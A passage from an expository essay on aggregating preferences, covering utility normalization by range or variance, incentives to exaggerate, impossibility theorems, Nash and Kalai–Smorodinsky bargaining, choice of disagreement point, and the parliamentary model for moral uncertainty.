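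Gonczarowski and Segev apply the measure to assigning objects, such as school places, without money. One common method lets people choose in random order. They show that no method that uses only people's rankings of the objects, and gives nobody a reason to lie, can have a worst-case inefficiency more than 28 percent lower than that of random order.

A small change to the fourth condition brings back relative utilitarianism. If the condition requires each person's worst outcome overall, rather than their worst undominated outcome, to stay as good as before, the range covers all options. The two rules therefore differ in whether dominated outcomes should count when setting the bottom of a person's range.

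There is a case for ignoring outcomes that no sensible group would choose, but a tiny change in one person's preferences can abruptly change which outcomes are on the frontier. Suppose that Ann comes to like D very slightly more than A, making her utilities 1 for D and 0.99 for A. Nothing dominates D any more, so Ben's range has to extend down to include it. A then beats C by 1.29 to 1.17. The group's choice has moved from C to A, whereas relative utilitarianism over all five options picks A both before and after the change.

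### Mild wants and desperate ones

The usual objection to equal ranges is that a person with mild wants counts as much as one with desperate wants. In Luce and Raiffa's example, which Fleurbaey and Zuber repeat, a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar. If the only outcomes are winning and losing the dollar, each person's scale runs from 0 to 1, so the dollar counts equally for both. The same objection applies to the symmetry between D and F. The proof would treat D and F as mirror images even if Ann's worst outcome were a minor annoyance and Ben's a catastrophe.

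Defenders such as Isbell and Segal reply that the rule treats people's best options as equivalent as a matter of fairness, and does not claim that people enjoy them equally. Karni and Weymark agree, following the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on ethical principle and not on scientific demonstration. They accept that an objective measure of well-being, if one existed, would probably not match their scale, but their approach treats differences in people's capacity for well-being as morally irrelevant.

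A more sceptical reply is that preferences don't show whether a person's wants are mild or desperate. If two people would make the same choices among all gambles over the options, they have the same utility function on the scale from 0 to 1, even if one is desperate and the other barely cares. A rule that uses only preferences, and ignores who holds them, has to treat these two people alike. This is correct, but it defends the rule only if there is a good reason to use only preferences.

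*Rational Bargaining* (2026) illustrates the drawback of such a restriction with an example in which one person values an indivisible item at 100 dollars and another values it at 50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first, but a rule that ignores the size of the numbers has to treat the case as if both valued it at 50. Willingness to pay is a poor guide when one of the two is rich, but the example still shows that useful evidence can exist outside the preferences over the options at hand. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that the economist Paul Samuelson's standard for what counts as a meaningful concept left economists without an accepted language for such evidence.

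Some of the missing information shows up in preferences when the list of outcomes is longer. Suppose the rich person and the poor person each value every doubling of wealth equally, and the conceivable outcomes for each run from one dollar to a million. An extra dollar then takes up over nine thousand times as much of the range for someone with ten dollars as for someone with a hundred thousand. The dying child's need showed up in the same way once the list included outcomes in which the other children died. Adding outcomes therefore answers the complaint in many ordinary cases. It does not help if one person has the same preferences as another across every conceivable outcome but feels everything less intensely. How to treat that case depends on whether their feelings can be compared at all.

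Longer lists also cause other problems. Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that if a person's consumption has no upper limit and more is always better, there is no best outcome to assign a utility of 1. Even with a limit, the method treats people oddly unequally if they differ in how cautious they are about risk. An extra dollar counts for more if it goes to the more cautious of two people when both have little, and for less when both have a lot. The point where this reverses can lie anywhere in the range and differ for every pair of people. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose setting the scales so that an extra dollar has the same value for everyone at the poverty line. This removes the need for a best outcome but requires someone to decide where the poverty line is.

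### Who decides which outcomes are conceivable

Peitler and Schlag take the range over all options that are possible in a given setting, and in some settings the limits of that range seem natural. They consider a firm with no production costs that sells to students and adults. If it can charge the two groups different prices, students pay 20 dollars and adults pay 35. Otherwise everyone pays 30. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, changes as follows:

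| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| One price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

Total surplus in dollars is higher when students and adults pay the same price than when they pay different prices. Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus as a fraction of the most it could get, which is its surplus if the price equalled the cost of production. That maximum is 40,000 dollars for students and 245,000 for adults. Different prices give each group 0.25 of its maximum, while a single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, different prices score higher on this measure.

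If the range covered only the two policies under discussion, every customer's utility would differ by a full point between them, so the policy preferred by the larger group would be chosen. The two ranges lead to opposite choices whenever students make up between roughly 29 and 50 percent of the customers.

Few political or personal choices have limits as clear as a price equal to cost. A planner could create a common worst point by including everyone's death among the conceivable outcomes, as some economists have done. Suppose that Ann would accept at most a one in 1,000 risk of death to get A instead of B, and that Ben would accept at most a one in 10,000 risk to get B instead of A. If A is Ann's best outcome and B is Ben's, her stake in the choice is 0.001 and his is 0.0001, so her preference counts ten times as much. She may care more about the choice, or she may be less afraid of dying,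 and we can't tell which from these answers.

An outcome that only one person dreads has a similar effect. Suppose we add a sixth option. For Ben, it is as far below D as D is below B. Ann finds it no better than A and no worse than E. Rescaling then halves the differences between Ben's utilities for the original five options, and A's lead over C grows from 0.04 to about 0.2. Ben loses influence over the choice between A, B and C because the new option is so much worse for him.

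Peitler and Schlag raise this danger about a related approach by Yves Sprumont, which takes the set of relevant outcomes as given. They warn that a planner who could pick that set freely could justify nearly any decision. Their own conditions determine how to use the set of conceivable options but not what belongs in it, so the warning also applies to their approach unless the setting itself limits which options count as conceivable.

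Taking each person's range over the menu avoids having to decide which outcomes are conceivable, but it gives power to whoever proposes options. If the menu is A, B, C and E, the group chooses B. Ann can make A win, without exaggerating her preferences, by proposing D, an option she likes as much as A and that nobody expects the group to choose.

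## Giving everyone the same variance, and the incentive to exaggerate

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's scale by two options alone, the best and the worst, so a single extreme option can shift the weights. Variance normalization uses all the options. It starts from a probability p for each option, which need not match the option's real chance of winning. A person's average utility is m, and their standard deviation σ measures how widely their utilities spread around it:

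σ² = p(A)·(u(A) − m)² + … + p(E)·(u(E) − m)².

We divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, σ, and add up the results. Everyone's rescaled utilities then have a variance of 1.

If the five options are equally likely, σ is about 0.409 for Ann and 0.333 for Ben. B wins with a score of about 3.49, against 3.43 for C and 3.35 for A. Ann now has about 45 percent of the total weight, just too little for A or C to win.

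### Why all-or-nothing tastes count for less

Ann has less weight than Ben because four of her five utilities lie at or near the ends of her scale, while most of his lie closer to the middle. The effect can be much larger with more options. Suppose Maya loves 50 of 100 options and detests the other 50, while Tom loves one, detests one and places the other 98 halfway between. On a scale from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 for Maya and about 0.07 for Tom, so equal variance makes Tom's utilities count about seven times as much as Maya's. With equal ranges, Maya would nearly always get her way, because Tom usually has nothing at stake and rarely more than half his range.

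The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord use a similar case against equal ranges in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss uncertainty between moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is right can add up how good an option is according to each theory, weighted by their confidence in that theory. This requires a common scale for the theories, just as a planner needs one for people. In their example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence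 in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001 percent. Equal variance gives the absolutist theory much less weight, because that theory sorts nearly all options into two groups.

### Equal say as distance and as voting power

Cotton-Barratt gave a geometric argument for equal variance in 2013. A person who is indifferent between all the options has no effect on which one wins, so Cotton-Barratt measured influence by how far someone's utilities are from complete indifference. Ann's five utilities are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, and the points that represent indifference, whose coordinates are all equal, form a line. The point on this line closest to Ann's has her average utility, 0.566, for every coordinate. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. This distance is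 about 0.91 for Ann and 0.75 for Ben. Each person's distance is √5 times their standard deviation, so equal distances require equal variances.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. If we add up the differences between coordinates without squaring them, the argument supports equalizing people's average distance from their median utility. If only the largest difference counts, it supports equalizing the ranges of their utilities. MacAskill and colleagues note that ordinary distance treats every direction in the space alike, but they admit it is not obviously the right measure.

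Another argument for equal variances concerns voting power. Suppose we slightly increase Ann's weight without knowing what everyone else wants. The increase can reverse the order of two options only if they were nearly tied, and the chance of a reversal is proportional to the difference between her utilities for them. She gains that same difference from a reversal, so her expected benefit from each pair is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference over all pairs is twice her variance, so people with equal variances benefit equally from the same small increase in weight.

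The argument is supposed to provide a common scale, but comparing Ann's benefit with Ben's already requires one. MacAskill and colleagues respond by requiring the same scale for measuring benefits and for adding utilities, and they prove that only equal variance meets this requirement. If influence means only the chance of changing the result, regardless of how much the person gains, the argument instead supports equalizing the average difference between pairs of utilities. For Ann and Ben, B wins under that rule too.

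### What counts as one option

Both arguments take the probabilities as given. Treating all options as equally likely looks neutral, but the result depends on how finely we divide the options. Suppose D comes in several colours and nobody cares which. If we count each colour as a separate, equally likely option, the winner changes:

| Versions of D | σ for Ann | σ for Ben | Ann's share of the weight | Winner |
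|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 0.333 | 0.449 | B |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.354 | 0.466 | C |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.357 | 0.474 | A |

Under equal variance, Ann can get the outcome she wants by proposing D in two more colours, though these extra versions would make no difference with equal ranges.

An obvious repair is to divide a single one-fifth probability among all the versions of D, but this requires knowing which differences matter. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong describes a form of the problem that is harder to fix, in which the options are plans for different circumstances. Suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. Ann cares only about one yes-or-no decision to be made in the rain, and Ben only about a similar decision in sunshine. If all plans are equally likely, Ann and Ben have the same σ. Now suppose the plans for rain can also depend on whether the next animal anyone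 sees is tall or short, with equal chances of each. Some plans then say yes in one case and no in the other, which gives Ann an expected utility halfway between her original two. Her σ falls by 29 percent and her weight rises by 41 percent, although nobody cares about the animal. Armstrong, who helped to develop these rules, considers this failure a big worry. Giving everyone the same range instead of the same variance avoids it.

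MacAskill and colleagues propose using the probabilities the decision-maker would have given each option before seeing any evidence. The scales then stay the same as the decision-maker learns more. But people may start from different probabilities, so a planner who combines their utilities must choose one set for everyone.

Using only the options on the current menu would be easier, but the group's choices could then form a cycle. Suppose 40 percent of people rank three options z, y, x from best to worst, 30 percent rank them x, z, y, and 30 percent rank them y, x, z. On a menu of two options, equal variance gives the same result as majority voting, as do equal ranges. The group then chooses y over x by 70 percent to 30, z over y by 70 to 30, and x over z by 60 to 40.

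### Which exaggerations pay

A planner who has to ask people for their utilities can't count on honest answers. With equal ranges and honest reports, A wins. But if Ben reports 1 for B and 0 for everything else, B wins with 1.20, against 1.00 for A. This lie gains him 0.7 in true utility.

*Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) explains why reports like Ben's usually help the voter in large elections. A single vote matters only when two candidates are nearly tied, and the chance that it decides between them grows with the difference between the voter's scores for the two. Of the two candidates most likely to tie, the voter should therefore give 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other. Every other candidate should get 1 if the voter prefers them to whoever would probably win otherwise, and 0 if not. Range voting then becomes approval voting, in which voters approve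 or reject each candidate. A theorem in *Preference Intensity Representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) likewise implies that allowing scores between 0 and 1 makes no strategic difference in large elections.

Intermediate scores can matter in small elections. In one of Smith's examples, a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for three candidates. The other votes total either 1, 1.1 and 1, or 0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the voter doesn't know which. Honest scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 elect the voter's favourite in the first case and their second choice in the other. No ballot of only 0s and 1s does as well.

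Equal variance makes it less useful to push everything to the ends of the scale, because this increases σ. With honest reports B wins, but Ann prefers A. If she reports 1 for A and D and 0 for the rest, her σ rises from 0.409 to 0.490, and B still beats A by 3.00 to 2.94. She can make A win by instead reporting 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for everything else, which lowers her σ to 0.316. A then gets 4.06, against 3.47 for C and 3.00 for B. To do this, she has to understate her liking for D, one of her two favourites.

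Ann can plan this lie only because she knows what Ben wants. Suppose instead that she thinks every pair of options is equally likely to be nearly tied. If her true utilities are u and she reports v, her expected benefit is proportional to the average, over all pairs of options x and y, of

(v(x) − v(y))·(u(x) − u(y)).

The first bracket determines Ann's chance of breaking a tie between x and y, and the second is what she gains if x wins instead of y. The average is twice the covariance of v and u. Because the rule fixes the variance of v, the covariance is largest when v is u on the new scale, so an honest report is best. Reporting 1 for A and D and 0 for the rest would give Ann 87 percent of the benefit of an honest report, and the lie aimed at A and B would give her 62 percent.

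For this to work for everybody, people must share beliefs about which options are likely to be close, and those beliefs must match the probabilities in the formula for σ. A single opinion poll can break this assumption. Smith considers a similar system in which the squares of each voter's scores must sum to 1. In that system, when voters know the front-runners from polls, they do best to use their whole allowance on them, which leaves them unable to express a view of the other candidates.

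The voting theorist Jameson Quinn has warned that it is far from realistic to assume people share the same beliefs, and that equal variance encourages particularly bad strategic voting. Equal ranges may therefore work better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly good system. If Ann and Ben each approve the options they like more than their own average, Ann approves A, C and D, and Ben approves B, C and E. C wins because both approve it.

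### The limits of honest reporting

No way of scaling and adding utilities can guarantee that honesty is always a person's best strategy. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that only a dictatorship gives every voter a report that is best whatever the others do. Their theorem applies to rules that don't use chance, when at least three options can win and people may have any preferences.

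A random dictatorship picks one person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and chooses that person's favourite, so nobody gains by lying. But Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that no other kind of rule based on people's rankings both removes the incentive to lie and respects unanimous preferences.

Also asking how strongly people prefer one option to another does not help. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that if no one can ever gain by lying, and an option that is everyone's favourite always wins, the rule must still be a random dictatorship. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. Suppose Ann's favourite is x and Ben's is y, but Ben likes x almost as much. Ben could make x certain by naming it as his favourite. Honesty must leave him at least as well off as that, so options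 other than x and y can have almost no chance of winning. The division of the probability between x and y can't depend on how strongly Ann and Ben say they care, because each would send whichever report gave their own favourite the larger share. The rest of the proof extends this to all utility functions and to more people.

A random dictatorship can be very wasteful. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. The second choice never wins, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite, and each voter may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting their favourite.

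Researchers have tried to avoid this result by weakening the honesty requirement. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) requires honesty to be the best strategy only for people whose utilities belong to a chosen set. Dutta and colleagues find that other rules become possible if differences in utility can't fall below some minimum, but these rules approach random dictatorship as that minimum shrinks towards zero. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) requires only that honesty be the best strategy on average, given voters' beliefs about one another. Even this requirement conflicts with efficiency, because voters still have an incentive to exaggerate.

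Börgers and Smith (2011), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules*, let each voter's best strategy depend on their beliefs about the others. For two voters, they find rules under which neither voter ever expects to do worse than under random dictatorship, and sometimes one expects to do better. But those expectations may be wrong. Judged by the voters' actual preferences, any rule that sometimes produces a higher sum of 0-to-1 utilities than random dictatorship also sometimes produces a lower one.

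In *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, Braverman (2021) proposes letting people set their own weights over many rounds. Everyone gets a budget of tokens. In each round, they choose how much weight to put on their own preferences and give up tokens for the loss this causes others. If the process settles down and people spend their tokens well, reporting their utilities honestly is close to optimal. Braverman thinks a proof that it always settles down is unlikely.

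### Changing preferences instead of misreporting them

Even if a planner could read people's preferences directly, making lies useless, people could still gain by changing their preferences beforehand. With equal ranges, Ben would get B if he came to regard every other option as equally terrible. Measured by his present utilities, he would gain 0.7, the same as from the lie. Political outrage and black-and-white thinking may have a similar effect, whether or not anyone adopts them on purpose. With equal variance, Ann would gain by coming to care intensely about A versus B and feel lukewarm about every other option.

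Hylland's theorem applies here too, because it concerns how the result depends on the utilities that enter the rule, whether Ben writes them on a ballot or actually acquires them. If people can change their preferences at will, and judge the change by their current preferences, random dictatorships are the only rules that always choose a unanimous favourite and never give anyone a reason to change.

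Changing one's preferences is harder than lying about them, and more harmful to oneself. Ben would carry his new contempt for A, C, D and E into the rest of his life, and would be miserable if one of them won. But parents and political movements can shape other people's preferences without suffering that harm themselves. A planner could weaken the incentive by using the preferences people had before they learned of the rule, but would then ignore any changes they had since made for good reasons.

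## Bargaining from a point of no agreement

Equalizing the ranges or variances of people's utilities determines how much each person counts, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from taking part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two people who each choose between two actions. If both look after themselves, each has a utility of 0. The first person could instead give up 1 unit of utility to raise the second person's by 3. Across the four combinations of actions, the two people's utilities have the same variance, so a planner who equalizes variances adds the utilities with equal weight and asks the first person to make the sacrifice. The first person gets nothing in return and would be better off not taking part.

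Bargaining theory starts from what each person gets if they fail to agree, which is the disagreement point, and counts only gains over it.

### Nash's product

Write d for the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers all options and lotteries x that leave neither person worse off than d, and picks the one with the largest product of gains:

(u(Ann, x) − u(Ann, d)) · (u(Ben, x) − u(Ben, d)).

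We don't have to choose a scale for anyone's utilities to use this rule. If we add a constant to Ben's utilities, it cancels in the subtraction. If we multiply them by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same x still has the largest product. We therefore don't need to know whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's.

Suppose we measure gains from each person's worst option, so that d is 0 for both. The product of Ann's and Ben's gains is 0.397 for C, 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and zero for D and E, so C is the best single option by this measure. A lottery with about a 90 percent chance of C and a 10 percent chance of A gives expected utilities of 0.668 for Ann and 0.596 for Ben, and their product is slightly higher, at 0.398.

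Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: no available lottery is better for both people than the solution.
- Scale invariance: shifting or stretching a person's utilities does not change which lottery is the solution.
- Symmetry: if the available pairs of gains stay the same when the two people trade places, both gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution and the disagreement point remain, the solution does not change.

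The last condition differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. It concerns the removal of options that the bargainers would not have chosen anyway.

The proof first rescales the gains so that the lottery with the largest product gives each person exactly 1, which for Ann and Ben means dividing her gains by 0.668 and his by 0.596. No available lottery can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into the (1, 1) lottery would push the product above 1. All the available gains therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no pair sums to more than 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for the larger set is (1, 1). By independence, it stays the solution when we remove the pairs that no available lottery gives.

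The proof also shows which weighted sum agrees with the solution. Each person's weight is one divided by their gain, which gives Ann about 47.1 percent of the total weight. This is the share at which A and C tie, so every lottery between them has the same score, and the sum alone does not determine the 90–10 mixture. We also had to find the solution before calculating the weights.

Nash meant to predict what two highly rational and equally skilled bargainers would expect to get, and the symmetry condition expresses their equal skill. Later work supports the prediction. In a model Treutlein describes, people take turns making offers, and the talks may break down after each refusal. As the risk of a breakdown shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, though this alone doesn't show that the outcome is fair.

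### Equal shares of the best possible gain

Most critics of Nash's rule have objected to its independence condition, as *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) does. Ann and Ben's options show one odd consequence of the rule. Without C, Nash's solution is a lottery with a 59 percent chance of A and a 41 percent chance of B, which gives Ann an expected utility of 0.671. Adding C lowers this to 0.668, even though C expands what the two can achieve together and does not change the best outcome either could hope for.

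Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with a condition that excludes such losses. It requires that a person never lose when new options are added without changing the other person's best possible gain. The resulting rule picks the efficient lottery that gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could gain. These fractions do not depend on the scales either. With d at 0 for both, Ann and Ben could each gain at most 1, and C gives each of them 63 percent of that maximum, so the rule picks C with certainty. Without C, each would get 62.7 percent from a lottery between A and B, so both benefit when C becomes available.

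C also maximizes a weighted sum for the narrow range of weights found earlier, but we have no reason to choose weights in that range until we know that C is the answer.

With more than two people, equal fractions can waste gains that some of them could still have. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoids this by making the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

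Treutlein objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats people who want the same thing. If a second person with exactly Ann's preferences joins the talks, Nash's product contains Ann's gain twice, and the Nash solution moves to a 71 percent chance of A and a 29 percent chance of C. With three people with Ann's preferences, the Nash solution is A for certain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at C, even if a thousand people share Ann's preferences and only one has Ben's. The rule therefore gives no weight to how many people hold a view, which someone who worries about minorities may welcome.

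### Why no single utility function will do

The earlier case of two agents who each want 90 percent of the universe, one for paperclips and the other for staples, comes from a comment on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post. If the point of no agreement is the fight they would otherwise have, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both recommend a fair coin toss for the universe, which raises each agent's chance from 30 to 50 percent.

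A planner with a VNM utility function cannot strictly prefer the coin toss. The planner's utility for a lottery is the average of its utilities for the outcomes, so a lottery is never better than the best of them. With unequal weights, the planner gives one side everything, and with equal weights it is indifferent between the coin toss and giving everything to either agent. Likewise, in Ann and Ben's case, Nash's product is higher for the 90–10 lottery than for A or C, but a weighted sum always ranks the lottery between A and C or equal to both.

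The comments also discuss Yudkowsky's suggested remedy of tossing the coin first and then building an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. The AI satisfies the VNM axioms, and both agents gain in expectation. One commenter found this unsatisfying because the bargainers have to work out the compromise themselves, and the resulting AI serves only one of them. Timing also matters, because anyone who learns that they have lost while they can still stop the project has a reason to stop it.

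A second difficulty is that the matching weights change from one choice to the next, which can make everyone worse off. Suppose one person has utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for options x, y and z, another has 4, 1 and 0, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. A coin toss will decide whether they choose between x and y or between y and z. If they can't use lotteries, maximizing Nash's product means choosing y both times, which gives each person 1. If they had agreed beforehand to maximize the unweighted sum of their utilities, they would have chosen x in the first case and z in the second, for an expected utility of 2 each. A commenter gave this example as an argument against maximizing the smallest utility, but it applies equally to bargaining case by case.

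The two people could avoid the loss by bargaining once, before the toss, over a plan for both cases. The plan with x and z then maximizes Nash's product. After that they can follow fixed weights, but only because the bargaining has already set them. So the fact that an efficient choice always maximizes some weighted sum is less informative than it sounds. Another commenter compares it to the fact that any whole number above 1 is a product of primes, from which we learn little about how the number was computed.

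### Choosing the disagreement point

Bargaining solutions do not require comparing different people's utilities, but the disagreement point determines much of what the weights would otherwise determine. The table applies Nash's rule to Ann and Ben with five different disagreement points.

| If they fail to agree | Ann's and Ben's utilities | Choice without lotteries | Choice with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
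| Each gets their worst | 0 and 0 | C | 90% C, 10% A |
| E happens | 0 and 0.5 | B | 56% B, 44% C |
| D happens | 1 and 0 | A | A |
| A coin decides who chooses, and Ann would choose A | 0.6 and 0.65 | No agreement | 94% C, 6% B |
| A coin decides who chooses, and Ann would choose D | 0.6 and 0.5 | C | 84% C, 16% A |

With D as the starting point, Ann already has the most she can get, so the rule picks the option that is best for Ben among those that leave her no worse off.

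Any of A, B and C can win, depending on where the talks start. The first row describes a failure that could never happen, since no option gives both people their worst at once, though it may look like the neutral choice. It also lets options that nobody would choose affect the result. If D and E are removed, both people's worst options change, and the solution becomes a 95 percent chance of C and a 5 percent chance of B. This does not violate Nash's independence condition, which applies only when the disagreement point stays the same.

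The status quo is easier to observe, and people are unlikely to resist a change that leaves them no worse off. But starting from the status quo favours whoever is already doing well. One reply to the paperclips comment describes a kidnapper who has enslaved somebody and would be worse off if the victim were released. If bargaining starts from the status quo, every acceptable agreement must leave the kidnapper no worse off than he is now.

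Using open conflict as the disagreement point favors the stronger agent. If the paperclip agent would win a fight with a probability of 50 percent and the staple agent with 10 percent, Nash's rule divides the remaining 40 percentage points equally, so their chances become 70 and 30 percent. It also rewards threats. In an example from Treutlein, two people each get 3 without an agreement and could get 4 each by cooperating. The second can threaten an action that would leave the first with −3 and the second with 2. If that threat sets the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives the second person 4.75 and the first 2.5, which is less than the first would have had if the two had never bargained. Treutlein thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, in which case threats should not set the disagreement point.

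The paperclips commenter nevertheless saw a practical reason to take conflict seriously, which is that people with the power to shut down an AI project will want to do so if it leaves them worse off. Another commenter was content to let some agents lose if they want a destructive fight. The two disagree about whether a group decision is an act of altruism or a deal that people have to be willing to accept. The same disagreement applies to Treutlein's opening example, because an altruist may well approve of giving up 1 unit of utility so that someone else gains 3.

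A third possibility is the minimum that each person can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. This favours people who can protect themselves. Someone whose neighbours could take everything has a guaranteed minimum close to nothing, even if the neighbours would never do so. It is also unclear which actions should count as available to each person in a vote, or when an AI serves many people.

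An equal split of resources does not depend on strength, but it favours people who can use a partial share. The paperclip agent and the staple agent each need 90 percent of the universe, so half is worthless to both. If the paperclip agent instead valued every bit of the universe equally, half would have a utility of 0.5 for it and still 0 for the staple agent. Starting from that split, Nash's rule would give the staple agent a 28 percent chance of getting its way, compared with 56 percent if both agents started from a utility of 0.

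A randomly chosen dictator gives everyone the same chance of getting their favourite outcome, however weak or poor they are. For the original paperclip and staple agents, this is already the fair coin toss, so they have nothing to bargain over. For Ann and Ben, the result depends on whether Ann says she would choose A or D, which she likes equally. If she says D, Ben's starting point drops from 0.65 to 0.5. Her utility under the final agreement then rises from 0.60 to 0.69, and his falls from 0.65 to 0.58. People who want others to suffer could exploit this baseline much further.

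With more than two people, even a natural disagreement point may not describe what happens if somebody walks away, because the others can still make a deal among themselves. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of three people gets 3 without any agreement, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating with each other. Nash's rule for all three gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two would therefore do better to leave. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has the same problem in this example.

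### A parliament of delegates

In 2009, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a form of bargaining for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Their parliamentary model can represent people who disagree equally well. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, another LessWrong post, reproduces Bostrom's summary. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates trade support on different issues and then vote. They bargain as if each option's probability of winning equaled its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes always wins.

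This deception prevents a group with 51 percent of the delegates from ignoring everyone else, because its delegates believe the other 49 percent of the votes could still decide the result. It also avoids the drawbacks of actually leaving decisions to chance. A small group can give up its influence on most issues in return for support on the one it cares about most. In Bostrom's example, someone who assigns 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risks.

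If the delegates made no trades, each would vote for their own favourite, so without an agreement they expect a lottery over the favourites, much like a random dictatorship. Some commenters proposed applying Nash's rule from that point, and others preferred a neutral starting point with more bargaining power for larger groups. Suppose one side has nine delegates and the other has one, and the available pairs of utilities are those whose squares sum to at most 1. Starting from the lottery with equal bargaining power, the smaller side gets a utility of about 0.29. If both sides start from zero and each delegate's gain is a separate factor in the Nash product, it gets 0.32. Combining the lottery starting point with a separate factor for each delegate counts the larger side's size twice, and the smaller side's utility drops to 0.16.

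The model works badly when there is only one decision. If 51 percent of the delegates slightly prefer one option and 49 percent think it would be a disaster, the minority has nothing to trade and loses. The dying child in the kindergarten would lose in the same way. With three groups and a series of two-way choices, the decisions can form a cycle, as they can under equal variance. Commenters suggested that the delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, so that they always have something to trade. Bostrom acknowledges that the model is incomplete. It has no rule for setting the agenda, and the delegates are not supposed to blackmail one another, but the model does not fully specify what counts as blackmail.

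### From a bargain to a ranking

A bargaining solution selects one option or lottery and does not rank the rest. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura turned Nash's product into a complete ranking, the Nash social welfare function. They replaced the disagreement point with an origin, a state so bad that everyone prefers every available option to it. If o is the origin, the group's score for x is

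log(u(Ann, x) − u(Ann, o)) + log(u(Ben, x) − u(Ben, o)).

Adding the logarithms of people's gains over the origin ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. The ranking depends only on proportional changes, so doubling Ann's gain makes up for halving Ben's. Kaneko and Nakamura derive the function from conditions that include anonymity, a Pareto condition and a version of Arrow's independence condition that also considers how people compare each option with the origin.

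The origin can be a catastrophe that nobody expects or threatens, so the ranking need not favor whoever is stronger in a fight. But somebody has to decide how bad the catastrophe is, and that choice can change the result. If the origin has a utility of −1 for both Ann and Ben, the product of their gains is 2.66 for C and 2.60 for A, so C wins. If the origin is at −3 for both, the product is 13.18 for C and 13.20 for A, so A wins. As the origin moves further away, the differences between the options become small compared with the distance to it, and multiplying the gains gives nearly the same ranking as adding them on a scale that starts at the origin.

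Ann and Ben may also differ in how much they dislike the origin. If its utility is −6 for Ann and −3 for Ben, B wins. If the two values are swapped, A wins. As with equal ranges, whoever dislikes the origin more loses influence.

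## Equality and fair lotteries

For the paperclip and staple agents, Nash's rule selected a fair coin toss. A planner who satisfies the VNM axioms can never strictly prefer such a toss to both of its possible outcomes. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, based an objection to Harsanyi on this feature of the axioms. Suppose a planner has one indivisible good, to which Ann and Ben have equal claims. Each would get a utility of 1 from receiving it and 0 from going without. The planner can give it to Ann or toss a coin for it. Many people find the toss fairer because it gives Ben a chance. But the expected total utility is 1 in both cases, so a planner who adds utilities with equal weights is indifferent.

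The independence axiom rules out preferring the toss. If Ann getting the good is as good an outcome as Ben getting it, then replacing "Ben gets it" with "Ann gets it" on one side of the coin cannot change how good the toss is. Ann then gets the good whichever way the coin lands, so the original toss is as good as giving it to her directly.

Giving up independence is not enough to avoid this conclusion. In *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) show that it also follows from a much weaker principle, which says that two gambles are equally good if their results are equally good however chance turns out. In the coin toss, Ann gets the good on heads and Ben gets it on tails. Either result is as good as Ann getting it, so the principle implies that the toss is only as good as giving it to Ann outright. Anyone who prefers the toss must reject this principle too,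 or describe the results differently.

### Replies to the objection

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that planners should meet the same standards of rationality as everyone else. Sen answered that this assumes the standards in dispute. Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which has already distributed talents and luck. Few people would want to reshuffle everyone's genes at random for the sake of fairness. A related worry is that someone who prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the good should want to toss again whenever Ann wins.

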